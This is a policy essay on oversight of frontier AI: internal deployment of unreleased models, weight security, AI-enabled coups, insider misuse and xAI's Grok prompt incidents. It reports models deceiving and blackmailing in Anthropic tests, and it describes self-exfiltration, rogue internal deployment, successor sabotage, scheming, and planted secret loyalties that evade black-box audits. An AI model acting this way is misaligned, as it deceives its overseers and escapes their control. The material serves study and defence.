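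In April 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview's above-trend gains came from factors other than AI doing the research. It concluded, less confidently than for any earlier model, that AI had not yet compressed two years of progress into one. By September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. His statement concerns the acceleration in the scenario and doesn't show that any company has used it to escape outside control.

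### Lessons from laboratories and a layered defence

Stix and colleagues devoted a chapter to precedents from other industries in which an organization can do harm with something it never sells. In the United States, for example, a laboratory that keeps the most dangerous pathogens must register with the federal government and have its staff vetted, whether or not it sells anything. METR also pointed to the rules for pathogens and nuclear technology, which require strong security long before anyone deploys the results.

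Medical trials support both sides of the comparison. METR cited trials of medical devices as a way to protect the eventual customer. But Kwon and Casper point out that drug companies must give the US Food and Drug Administration detailed trial protocols and results before and during testing, so the regulator gets this information when a drug's risks are least understood. A frontier developer could comply with a rule modelled on final drug approval without telling the regulator anything about the equivalent of the trials.

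These comparisons support the principle that oversight can begin before a sale, but they are less helpful in deciding when it should begin. Biologists can list the pathogens that need special care, and a laboratory knows whether it has any of them. A developer trains many experimental models, most of them harmless, and may have to use a model to learn what it can do. A rule that covered every model would impose pointless work, but identifying only the dangerous ones would require the early tests that METR wanted.

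Apollo recommends several layers of safeguards, so that one may catch what another misses. Developers would extend their existing safety policies, which cover release, to internal use, and look for signs that a model is scheming, or pursuing its own goals while hiding them. They would write down who may use an internal model, for what purposes and with which resources, and set up bodies within the company to oversee internal use. They would share the most important facts about their internal systems with selected outsiders, including governments. Finally, companies and governments would prepare together for an emergency in which the other layers had failed.

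The layers protect much better against a model that starts to hide its work than against a chief executive who is gathering power. Everyone at the company has reason to want the monitoring of a model to succeed, but a chief executive has authority over the usage rules and oversight bodies needed to restrain that person. Only the disclosure to outsiders would still work as intended in that case, and it depends on the company telling the truth. To check that it was, a government would need inspectors or whistleblowers.

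### Spies, sabotage and the case for waiting

*Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, a 2025 report by Acharya and Delaney from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), considers the same months of internal use from the perspective of American national security. An internal model may be well ahead of any public one in hacking, biology and AI research. Acharya and Delaney argue that this makes it a prime target for foreign states, and that the industry's current security is probably too weak to stop them.

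Acharya and Delaney share much of Apollo's concern about misaligned models and give useful names to what such models might do. In an "internal rogue deployment", an AI runs unauthorised copies of itself on the company's own servers. In "self-exfiltration", it leaks itself outside the company. In "successor sabotage", it corrupts the development of later models. The two reports differ most on the risk that a company's own leaders become too powerful, which Acharya and Delaney's summary leaves out, though it covers thieves, saboteurs and rogue AIs. They see government's role mainly as helping the developer, with intelligence about attackers and with evaluations that would also let officials see more of what the developer has built.

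Delaney made the argument at greater length in AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), which calls unreleased models both America's greatest technological advantage and a serious vulnerability. A foreign state that waits for a public release before stealing a model will always be some months behind, so to catch up it has to steal the internal one. The article gives examples of poor security. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models.

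AI companies want to keep spies out, but an article in AI Frontiers argues that they have financial and competitive reasons to spend too little on security. RAND's work on securing model weights ranks protection from level 1, enough against amateur hackers, to level 5, enough against the world's most capable attackers. In 2025 Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with level 2. According to the article, level 5 would be too expensive for any single company, and measures such as cutting a network off from the internet would slow down research, so a company that spends less on security might get ahead. Some of the work, such as fixing flaws in widely used free software, also benefits competitors, so each company is tempted to leave it to the others. Good security takes a long time to build, so a company that waits for a break-in before investing in it can't put it in place quickly.

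This explains how security can be inadequate even though every developer would like more of it. The conflict of interest is still much milder than in Apollo's second scenario, because a developer that accepts government help against foreign spies gives up some speed and privacy but keeps its power. That may make the IAPS agenda easier for companies to support.

Delaney also gives the best argument for leaving an interval between internal use and release. Developers spend these months testing and improving their models, which Delaney endorses. Delaney proposes also using the interval as an "adaptation buffer", in which society prepares for a new capability before everyone has it. Security firms could use an unreleased model to find and repair software flaws before criminals get a similar model. Anthropic did something like this in April 2026, when it withheld Mythos Preview from general release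 and offered it to organisations that maintain important software.

Rules that simply discourage internal use could be counterproductive. Researchers cannot find a model's faults if they cannot work with it, and a company could escape the rules by releasing the model sooner, giving the public access to any dangerous capability. METR's proposals largely avoid these problems because they call for tests before *widespread* internal use. A small group could study the model under close control while the rest of the company waited. AI Frontiers makes a compatible proposal that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already evaluates models before release, start its evaluations earlier in development.

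The remaining conflict is about speed. Such a rule does little harm to a company that only wants to study its model, but one that wants every engineer to start using the model immediately will lose some productivity each day. The adaptation buffer also has a drawback, because the longer society takes to prepare, the longer the company has exclusive use of the model.

Like METR, Delaney compares AI to nuclear power, but he draws a political lesson. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, public hostility led to rules so strict that, by his account, construction of new American plants stalled until 2013. He wants moderate rules for AI now to prevent an accident that would lead to crippling ones. This history is too simple, because utilities had begun to cancel reactors for economic reasons before 1979. The argument may still appeal to AI developers, since a backlash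 would hurt them.

### How far ahead an internal model might be

These arguments are more pressing if the internal model is far ahead of the public one. A simple calculation gives a rough idea of the distance. Suppose that some measure of capability doubles every *d* months, and that the public gets each model *g* months after the company's staff. At time *t* the internal model scores

C₀ × 2^(t/d)

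where C₀ is the score at the start. The public model is where the internal one was *g* months ago, so it scores

C₀ × 2^((t − g)/d)

Dividing the first expression by the second gives the internal lead, which is a factor of 2^(g/d).

METR's time horizon is a suitable measure. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model can complete about half the time. In August 2025 AI Frontiers cited a doubling time of roughly seven months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put it at roughly four, so the table uses four months and shows seven for comparison.

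Two of the three gaps concern Mythos Preview, because its release had two stages. Anthropic gave staff the first early version on 24 February 2026 and announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April, when only selected partners could use it. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the company developed its Fable models to bring this level of capability to more people. The system card for Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June, 105 days after staff had received Mythos Preview. In the last row, that date counts as the date of general release.

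| Gap between internal use and outside access | Length in months | Lead if capability doubles every 4 months | Lead if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, to public release | 6 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Mythos Preview, to selected partners | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Mythos Preview, to general release of similar capability | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

A lead of 2.8 means that if the public model can manage two-hour tasks, the internal one can manage tasks of about 5.7 hours. The GPT-4 row applies a rate of progress from 2026 to a six-month gap from 2022 and 2023, so it illustrates what such a gap would mean now, not GPT-4's actual lead.

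Developers' lead over the public could also grow even if they kept to their usual release schedule. With a constant gap of six months, the formula gives a lead of 1.8 if the doubling time is seven months, 2.8 if it is four months, and 8 if it is two months. Apollo feared that automated AI research could speed up progress, which would shorten the doubling time and increase the lead.

These numbers are estimates of the lead, and the errors go in both directions. They are calculated as if staff had the finished model from the first day, but Anthropic gave its staff an early version and kept working on it, so the true lead was probably smaller at first. A competitor may also release an equally good model during the gap, which would reduce the lead over the general public. But the numbers could also be too low, because the company may already be using a model's successor by the time customers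 get the model.

METR's measure mostly concerns software work, so applying the formula to Voice Engine's gap of more than a year would not show that OpenAI was eight times ahead in imitating voices. Measurement has become difficult even for software. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR treats values above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Mythos Preview had already measured at least 16 hours.

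Most importantly, a small factor can accompany a large change in danger. For the six weeks before its announcement, the formula gives Mythos Preview a lead of only 1.3. Yet Anthropic reports that the model could independently find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, a large advance on earlier models. A capability that is useless to an attacker below a certain level does not become dangerous at a steady rate. The factor also doesn't account for a model's permissions, its safeguards or the number of copies running. A company that is three months ahead and lets its model change training code unsupervised may be taking a greater risk than one that is six months ahead and keeps its model in a sealed test environment.

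### Reasoning without internal data

METR, Apollo and IAPS were writing from outside the AI companies, and in 2025 they still lacked the figures on internal use that had been missing in 2024, as Stix and colleagues acknowledged. They relied instead on definitions, scenarios, comparisons with other industries, and the few dates that companies had made public.

The lack of data weakens some of their claims more than others. METR's main point needs hardly any data, since a test in July cannot prevent a theft in January at any company. Apollo's first scenario depends partly on how models behave, and outsiders had some experimental evidence about that. AI Frontiers cites Anthropic tests in which 16 leading models all engaged in deception, and even blackmail, when it helped them achieve their goals. The situations were artificial, so the tests show that such behaviour is possible but not how common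 it is in a company's daily work. The scenario also depends on how closely developers supervise their models, which outsiders knew very little about. The second scenario relies on forecasts of future systems, so even complete records from 2025 would not have settled it.

Even after the think tanks' reports, Kwon and Casper found in January 2026 that governments and the public generally lacked basic visibility into internal deployment. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* made the same complaint in April. By then, one outside organisation, METR, had seen much more. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them.

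## From April 2025: research on AI-enabled coups and company leaders

In Apollo's second scenario, a company gains power without outsiders noticing. *AI-Enabled Coups*, published the same month, describes how someone could use such power to take control of a state. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote it for Forethought. Davidson and Finnveden did most of the research while working for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The three think a head of state or a military official could also carry out an AI-enabled coup, and much of the report is about presidents and generals rather than chief executives.

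### Why a coup needs other people

Forethought starts by observing that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse orders. In 1973, for example, the two most senior officials in the US Justice Department left their posts rather than fire the prosecutor investigating President Nixon.

Even a tiny group of plotters needs everyone else to stand aside. Sixty soldiers removed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Davidson explained such cases in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, using a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so they try to be on whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that the army supports them, and if nobody contradicts the announcement, it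 soon becomes true. In a mature democracy, soldiers expect their colleagues to defend the constitution, which makes the bluff much harder.

AI would end this dependence if it could do all these people's jobs, including the fighting. Forethought estimates how large an AI workforce could be by 2030. The largest AI company might then have computing power equal to 100 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between

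10²³ / 10¹⁷ = 1 million and 10²³ / 10¹³ = 10 billion

copies. An AI can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while an average American works about 1,800. This multiplies the workforce by roughly five, to between 5 million and 50 billion human workers.

For comparison, about 20 million people worldwide work full-time in research and development. Forethought claims that AI could supply far more labour for weapons research, hacking and strategy than the whole world does now. This clearly follows at the top of the range, which Forethought thinks is more plausible. At the bottom, the company would have a quarter as many workers as the world has researchers, so the claim would depend on how few people work in those fields and how much better the AI is than they are.

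The calculation also assumes AI that is better than top human experts, which did not exist in 2025. Forethought cites company leaders who expected human-level AI within a decade, and a 2023 survey of researchers whose median answer ranged from 2047 to 2116, depending on the definition.

### Open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

If AI can replace people, three things could help a small group take power. The AI systems in an institution might openly obey its leader, they might secretly obey someone else, or only a few people might have access to the most capable AI.

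AI that openly obeys one person mainly helps heads of state. A president could publicly insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief. Davidson told AXRP that this might be legal in the United States, because nobody wrote the Constitution with a robot army in mind, although he thought it would go against the Constitution's clear intention.

Forethought also imagines a company whose managers openly train an AI system to work as an engineer and follow any legal instruction. They reject ethical limits because these would slow the work. Planting a secret loyalty in the next model may not be illegal, so the AI system would do it if asked.

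Secret loyalty is the factor most relevant to company leaders, who have no authority to command an army. A secretly loyal model would look for ways to advance one person's interests in any situation, whereas a backdoored model misbehaves only on a few chosen inputs. Forethought judged that in 2025 it would be very difficult to put even a basic secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed, because too many staff would be involved. If AI did the research, an executive would no longer need those staff. Davidson told AXRP that the employees who shape a model's character in the last stages of training might also be well placed to add a secret loyalty, especially if they could see the tests their colleagues use to find hidden goals.

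Company leaders have exclusive access to their best models by default, whereas a head of state would have to intervene to get it. This access matters more the further ahead the leading company is. Davidson estimated a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress. A company four months ahead of its rivals could then have an advantage like that of ChatGPT over GPT-2, a much weaker model from about three years earlier.

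There was evidence against such a large lead. Only four groups trained the most expensive kinds of model between 2000 and 2020, but more than twenty had done so since. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was also falling by a factor of three each year, which helps followers catch up. Forethought believed that rising costs, faster research and government centralisation would outweigh these trends. If it is wrong about faster research, a chief executive would have much less to gain from exclusive access.

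### Rules for models and checks on companies

Forethought proposes a rule to block each of the main paths to a coup.

| Path to a coup | Who might take it | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI openly obeys one person | Head of state or senior officer | No individual controls enough military AI to stage a coup |
| Military AI is secretly loyal to one person | Mainly an AI company's executives | AI refuses to help insert secret loyalties, and the military uses AI from several developers |
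| Someone hacks military AI | Anyone with much better hacking AI than the defenders | Defenders use powerful hacking AI to secure critical systems before its wide release |
| AI builds a new military force quickly and secretly | Head of state, officer or executive of a near-monopoly | Government bodies closely oversee AI weapons development |
| A conventional coup, or a leader's gradual removal of checks | Mainly heads of state and officers | Government AI does not serve party interests |

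Two further rules apply to every path. AI should follow the law, and many people should have access to AI that is good at planning and strategy, so that nobody can outmanoeuvre everyone else.

Some of these rules would go into a model spec, a document that describes how a developer wants its models to behave and guides their training. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its similar document a constitution. In April 2025 Forethought judged that existing rules for AI behaviour were not designed to address coups, because AI could not yet help much with one.

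A company's leaders can get around even a well-written ban on helping with a coup, because the company writes the rule and trains the model. They could use a helpful-only copy, or train in a secret loyalty that overrides the published rules. Forethought quotes an early 2025 document in which OpenAI confirms that it makes helpful-only models for research. A customer reading the Model Spec would therefore learn little about what a model might do for an executive.

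For this reason Forethought wants security measures that work against even the most senior insiders. A company could require several people to approve any use of a helpful-only model, or avoid making such models except for particular tests. To make secret loyalties harder to insert, it could give different teams control of different stages of training and have several people review the code. It could also take a digital fingerprint of the finished model, so that later checks would show whether anyone had altered it. These defences still leave a gap, because researchers routinely retrain models, and retraining can remove safeguards.

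A chief executive could order staff to drop most of these measures, but would find it harder to remove checks that outsiders control. Forethought proposes independent auditors with access to models, training data and code, and contracts that let both the government and the company veto dangerous uses. It also wants companies to tell legislators from all major parties what their models can do and who is using the computing power. By 2025 some developers had voluntarily promised to share information about their models' capabilities, in some cases including models used only internally. The promise in OpenAI's Charter about concentrating power concerns the company's own conduct more directly, but the Charter includes no such outside check.

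Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but argues that safeguards would still help because many leaders might consider a coup only if an easy opportunity came up. Its example is an executive who asks a helpful-only model for advice and learns that taking power would be the best way to achieve their goals. If the company had never made that model, the executive might not have had the idea. This is a good argument for adopting safeguards early, but it is less reassuring about someone who already intends to take over.

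### Could a company take over a state?

Davidson told AXRP that a coup by a company was "more of a speculative idea" than one by a head of state, because there is so little precedent. The closest example he could find was an American fruit company that arranged a coup in a much poorer country. He knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to take power. Manufacturers need the state's soldiers to operate those weapons, and because several companies supply the army, the companies would have to conspire. AI could change this if weapons no longer needed soldiers and one company's AI designed most of the weapons.

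Even then, the company would have to hide the secret loyalty for years, from its own employees as well as from the army. If anyone had kept a copy of the model, a better test invented five years later could expose the plot. Davidson suggested that developers deposit copies of their models somewhere safe for auditors to test in future. The loyalty would also have to spread from a general-purpose model to hundreds of specialised systems that control different weapons, while military contractors checked the designs. Davidson did not know whether this was possible and thought it might be very hard.

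The interviewer, Daniel Filan, also argued that a company able to train a model to hide its loyalty from everyone else should worry that the model is hiding something from the company too. He suggested that a chief executive with a comfortable life might not risk even a one-in-twenty chance of handing power to the AI. Davidson replied that a company could teach the model to pass outsiders' tests while keeping its own, better tests secret from the model. But he accepted that plotters would probably have to get their AI into the army faster than their competitors did, and that fear of misaligned AI would make them hesitate.

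A company that built its own army would not need to corrupt the state's military to stage a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company automates its research, earns trillions of dollars and fills factories with robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to build tiny drones that disable key military and government officials. Forethought thinks gaining industrial dominance first is more plausible than building a secret army from the start, because the factories would look like an ordinary business until the company converted them to military use.

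Forethought explains why competition law might not stop such a company in time. Cases take years, American law allows monopolies that have not behaved anti-competitively, and a chief executive could hide the company's size behind subsidiaries. This is convincing, but a government that saw a private robot workforce as a military threat would not have to rely on competition law. Forethought itself thinks governments may centralise AI development for national security reasons. For the scenario to work, officials would have to overlook the danger, depend on the company too much to act, or act too late.

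When Filan asked how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States, Davidson answered 10% and called the number "very made up". He reasoned in part that two of the necessary steps might each have a probability of about 40%, which gives 16% for both. He then wondered whether 10% was too low, because either a company or a head of state could attempt a coup. The 10% is therefore not an estimate for companies alone. As evidence that company leaders will use AI to increase their influence, Davidson said that Musk was changing Grok's prompts to promote his political views. But xAI blamed employees for the two Grok episodes in early 2025, so on the company's account they are not evidence of Musk's intentions.

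### Rivals, governments and the law

A strong competitor would make a coup by one company much harder. Davidson suggested to AXRP that two developers that train their models separately could check each other's models for secret loyalties. The army could also let one company's AI control a robot and give the other company's AI the power to shut the robot down. A plotter would then have to corrupt both systems. Davidson thought that two developers would provide much of the benefit of competition, but they would need to be similarly capable. A company years behind might not be able to find a loyalty the leading company had hidden.

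*Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists reasons why power may remain distributed without any special effort. AI may never become very persuasive or very good at research. If automated research speeds up progress only slightly, competitors will keep up. Voters, the media and existing institutions may also respond effectively once they see what is happening, since most of them would lose from a seizure of power. 80,000 Hours still considers the risk among the world's most pressing problems, partly because events may move too fast for that response.

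Government oversight is also risky, because an official who can inspect and direct AI companies may be able to use their models to take power. 80,000 Hours acknowledges this, and its fictional scenario shows how a company might benefit from oversight too. In the scenario, the US government places all AI development under a council of officials and executives, with three of the nine seats going to a company called Apex AI. Apex also supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers, which subtly favour Apex. When the president tries to block a merger that Apex wants, the council's economic models predict disaster and the president's proposal fails.

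Forethought advises against merging the leading developers into one national project unless other risks make it necessary. Nobody outside the project would know enough to audit it, and every part of the government would depend on one supplier. Davidson was less opposed in the AXRP interview, because he thought companies faced so few constraints in 2025 that a carefully designed national project might reduce the risk of a coup. He expected a system of several regulated companies to reduce it more.

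The answer to the objection therefore depends on who provides the oversight. Davidson sees fewer technical obstacles for a president than for a company, because a president can openly demand obedient AI. Giving the executive branch sole control would therefore reduce the danger from companies but increase the danger from a president, which may be greater. Forethought's proposal to involve the legislature, the courts and independent auditors avoids the worst of this trade-off, if they have enough expertise to notice when the company or the president is misleading them.

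The rule that AI should follow the law would apply to both presidents and executives, but its effect depends on what the law prohibits. A robot army that obeys only the president might be legal, and so might planting a secret loyalty in an AI system. Forethought therefore wants a separate ban on secret loyalties. A leader with a very capable AI adviser might also find a loophole that human soldiers would reject as absurd but that an AI system applying the law literally would accept.

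Filan worried that perfectly law-abiding AI could make countries too stable. The United States began with an illegal break from Britain, and people in an authoritarian state may have good reason to break its laws. Davidson agreed that this was a serious problem. If California illegally declared independence with wide public support, an automated army would have to respond in some way, and its designers would have determined how in advance, perhaps without realising it. He suggested, as one option, that AI could predict how Supreme Court judges would rule if they were acting in good faith. This standard is vague, but people follow similarly vague ones all the time, and Davidson thought AI could too.

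### Testing for secret loyalties

Davidson told AXRP that the most valuable technical work would be finding loyalties that someone had deliberately hidden in a model. Many researchers had studied how a model might develop bad goals by accident, but very few had studied how an insider might plant one and help the model pass tests. He wanted to know what kind of access would let an auditor reliably detect a planted goal. He also thought companies would eventually have a commercial reason to care, because governments would want assurances before putting AI into critical systems.

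In May 2026, Lamerton and Roger gave a partial answer in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They produced what they describe as the first test models with narrow secret loyalties. These models normally behaved like ordinary assistants. But when a user showed extreme views that would help a particular politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act. They did this in about 70% of the test conversations that met the condition, and almost never for a different politician.

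The researchers then tried to detect the loyalty through black-box auditing, in which the auditor can only send the model text and read its output. Auditors who did not know which politician the model favoured never found the loyalty with the standard techniques, even if they knew what kind of conversation would trigger it. Once they knew the politician, their most successful technique worked in 17% of attempts on one model and less often on the others. An automated auditing tool that was not given the politician's identity could not reliably distinguish the loyal models from ordinary ones, even when it was given the trigger. When it was given both, its scores still did not consistently separate the medium-sized loyal model from the ordinary version, although people who read the transcripts could see a difference.

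Checking the training data worked better. Another AI model rated samples of the data for anything concerning and could pick out the harmful examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, although it became less precise as the proportion fell. Forethought cites an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which teams with access to the training data found a model's hidden objective and a team with only black-box access did not.

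These results support Forethought's demand that auditors see more than the finished model, but they don't show that an audit would catch a chief executive. Lamerton and Roger used fairly small models with one fixed beneficiary and a narrow trigger, and they knew that the data they gave the monitor was complete. An executive might delete the incriminating data or give auditors a different dataset. The loyalty they tested was also much simpler than the flexible kind in Forethought's scenarios. A flexible loyalty might be easier to detect because it would affect more of the model's behaviour, or harder because it would have no single trigger.

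Lamerton and Roger used openly available models, so developers' secrecy can't explain why nobody had published a similar experiment earlier, though the idea was quite new.

### Power without a coup

A company could also become too powerful without anyone planning to overthrow a government. 80,000 Hours defines extreme power concentration as a small number of people making all the important decisions about the future. A coup in one country would not meet this definition, although it could be a large step towards it. Economic growth and control of information could also lead to such a concentration of power.

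For example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI might outgrow the rest of the economy. Suppose it starts with 1% of world output, more than any company has today, and its output doubles each year relative to everyone else's. The ratio of its output to theirs starts at 1 to 99, so it reaches half of world output after log₂ 99 (about 6.6) years and 99% after another 6.6. It is doubtful that any company could keep a monopoly for thirteen years at that rate of growth. 80,000 Hours calls these economic routes quite speculative.

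A smaller share could still weaken a democracy. Governments have a financial reason to keep their citizens healthy and productive, because they depend on taxes from people's work. If most revenue came from AI companies instead, governments might listen to the companies more and to voters less. Forethought compares this to countries that depend on oil or other natural resources, whose leaders need their citizens less.

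People would also find it harder to object if they relied on AI advisers that slightly favoured the companies that made them. A company might train in this bias deliberately, or it could arise through careless training. 80,000 Hours describes several ways power could become concentrated, and considers this kind of interference with public understanding the least studied.

This wider account makes the risk easier to believe, since it doesn't require anyone to build secretly loyal drones or surround a parliament. But most safeguards against coups would do little to reduce this risk. A model that refuses to help with crimes will still help its developer sell services, lobby politicians and buy factories. The relevant remedies are closer to tax, competition policy and the Windfall Clause. Many more people work on those subjects in general, although 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen working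 on AI-driven power concentration.

Some people might welcome a degree of power concentration. A single developer would not have to neglect safety to stay ahead of competitors, and fewer people would have access to AI that could help make biological weapons. If one country held all the power, there would be no more wars between great powers. The main attraction is a lower risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power for themselves.

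Suppose rule by a small group would destroy a tenth of the future's value, and an AI takeover would destroy all of it. A policy that made rule by a small group five percentage points more likely would reduce the future's expected value by 0.5%. If the policy also made an AI takeover one percentage point less likely, that would increase expected value by 1%, so the policy would be worthwhile. It would not be worthwhile if rule by a small group were much worse than assumed, or if concentration did not reduce the risk of AI takeover at all.

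The leader of an AI-enabled coup would have to trust AI with weapons when few humans could keep it under control, and that AI might only be pretending to be loyal. 80,000 Hours adds that the struggle to become the only developer might encourage more recklessness than ordinary competition does, but it considers the overall effect on other AI risks unclear. Some measures reduce the risk of both coups and misaligned AI. For example, an audit for hidden goals can catch a goal that a person planted as well as one that arose by accident.

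### The danger of publishing

Research on how to seize power could help someone who wants to do it. For this reason, 80,000 Hours advises most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly. It warns that publicity could give ambitious people ideas, provoke opposition from those who hope to benefit from a power grab, or start a scramble in which people try to take power because they think others are about to.

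The worry about giving people ideas is fairly weak for a general report like Forethought's. Davidson said one of its main paths, in which a president makes all military robots personally loyal, would be obvious even without AI advice. The leaders Forethought fears would also have AI advisers much better at planning than the report's three authors. The worry is more serious for technical work. A detailed method for hiding an AI's loyalty from auditors might help an employee who could not have invented it, even if its authors published it to improve detection.

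80,000 Hours prefers work on transparency and audits to detailed descriptions of possible attacks, because safeguards are harder to misuse. Davidson partly disagreed, telling AXRP that he wanted people to study how secret loyalties could pass from a company's models to military systems, and who controls the military's purchases of AI, because such details show which safeguards are needed. Both positions are reasonable. Researchers could publish the safeguards and share the most sensitive details only with auditors and governments, but the public would then have to trust those institutions to act on what they learned.

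The risk of a scramble for control is harder to dismiss, and OpenAI's history provides some evidence for it. Fear that Google would control AI helped start OpenAI, but the question of who would control OpenAI was left unsettled, and two years later the fear was that Musk would. A reader of Forethought's report could similarly try to put allies in charge of an AI company instead of supporting limits on whoever runs it.

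For this reason, Davidson recommends less accusatory language. In many settings he would rather talk about "system integrity" than about coups and secret loyalties. System integrity means that an AI system does what its maker claims and nobody has tampered with it. A company can adopt that goal without admitting that its chief executive might be dangerous, and a customer who distrusts the chief executive can still demand proof that the goal has been met. But the softer language could also make it easier to leave the chief executive out of the tests, so a company that promises system integrity would still have to say whether its safeguards apply to its own leaders.

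## 2025 and 2026: misuse by staff with privileged access

A chief executive who plants a secret loyalty in a model is an extreme case of insider misuse. A more ordinary case is an engineer or contractor who uses a legitimate login for something the company would never approve. Maheshwari and colleagues consider insiders who misuse an internal model, steal it or maliciously modify it, possibly with help from a foreign government or a criminal organisation. A more powerful model lets such a person do more damage and is more valuable to steal.

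### What an insider can reach

Customers get a finished product with filters and a usage policy. Some staff can access its components, as well as models that customers never see. Each kind of access has a fairly standard safeguard, mostly borrowed from ordinary computer security.

| Access | Possible harm | Ordinary safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only models | The model helps with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, where the public version would refuse | A second person approves each project |
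| Unreleased models | One person has abilities that outsiders have had no time to prepare for | Only staff whose work requires the model can use it |
| System prompts | A single edit changes what a chatbot tells all its users | Someone other than the author reviews every change before it goes live |
| Training data | A hidden fault or bias passes into the model, and perhaps into its successors | Independent reviewers check the data, and a log records who changed it |
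| Model weights | A thief can run the model without the company's filters or monitoring | Very few people can reach the weights, and the company encrypts them |
| Accounts exempt from monitoring | Misuse leaves no record | Logging covers every account, including administrators', and other people read the logs |

Security engineers use "least privilege" to mean that people get only the access their current work requires. Stix and colleagues recommend a version of this rule for unreleased models, with tiers of access based on need and possibly on security clearances.

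The more people have privileged access, the more likely it is that at least one of them will misuse it. If each person has a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year, independently of everyone else, the chance that at least one of *n* people does is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 63% for 1,000 people and 5% for 50. The 0.1% is invented, but giving fewer people access lowers the risk for any small rate of misuse. The calculation also assumes that everyone is equally dangerous, but the 50 who keep their access may include people senior enough to change the rules.

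A company cannot easily do without helpful-only models, because testers learn little about what a model knows about viruses if it refuses to discuss them. Maheshwari and colleagues note that Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in a virology trial, which compared people helped by that model with people helped by an older model and people who had no AI help. The safeguard therefore has to allow this kind of work while making it hard for one person acting alone to use the same model for other purposes.

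### From stolen weights to altered prompts

RAND's 2024 catalogue of ways to steal a model's weights, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, treated insiders mainly as possible thieves. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* explains that the researchers also estimated which attackers could use each method, from opportunistic criminals to the best-equipped states. RAND highlighted measures that companies could take immediately, including letting fewer people access the weights, setting up programmes to detect insider threats, and hiring outsiders to simulate attacks.

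The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, associates insider threats with level 3 of RAND's five security levels, alongside fairly advanced criminal groups. The speaker also says that researchers' laptops sometimes still hold model weights. Google had described Gemini 2.5 as aligned with level 2, so by this classification its protection might not have stopped a determined employee.

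RAND later extended its framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. Unlike weights, which a company can keep in one place, these insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* develops RAND's highest security level into requirements for data centres that might have to resist the world's most capable state attackers. Both projects aim to stop secrets from getting out, but an employee can do harm without leaking any.

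xAI had two incidents in 2025, neither of which involved theft. In February, someone added an instruction to Grok 3's prompt telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* credits the discovery to an X user known as Wyatt Walls, who posted screenshots of the prompt. Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said the employee responsible had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". According to eWeek, he also said that the employee had seen negative posts on X and thought the change would help, and that code reviewers had missed it.

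*xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Babuschkin as saying that Musk "was not involved at any point" and that the system had worked as it should, because users could read the prompt and complain. This is partly fair, but *X chatbot Grok 3 rebels against Musk and Trump, gets briefly censored* (The Decoder, 2025) points out that the prompt also told Grok never to display its instructions. Babuschkin said this was only to stop the instructions from appearing in answers by accident.

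The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. xAI's statement, quoted by IT-Online, describes an unauthorised modification that directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". This time, users' only evidence of the change was Grok's off-topic answers about "white genocide". *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that xAI did not disclose who had changed Grok or how. Grok told users what its instructions had been, but chatbots often invent such explanations.

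In February the reviewers had missed the change, and in May, xAI said, someone had circumvented the review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change, add checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and have a team watch for bad answers around the clock. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that the prompts did appear on GitHub, but outsiders could not check the new review process in the same way. xAI did not say whether the May change also caused an answer in which Grok questioned the number of people killed in the Holocaust.

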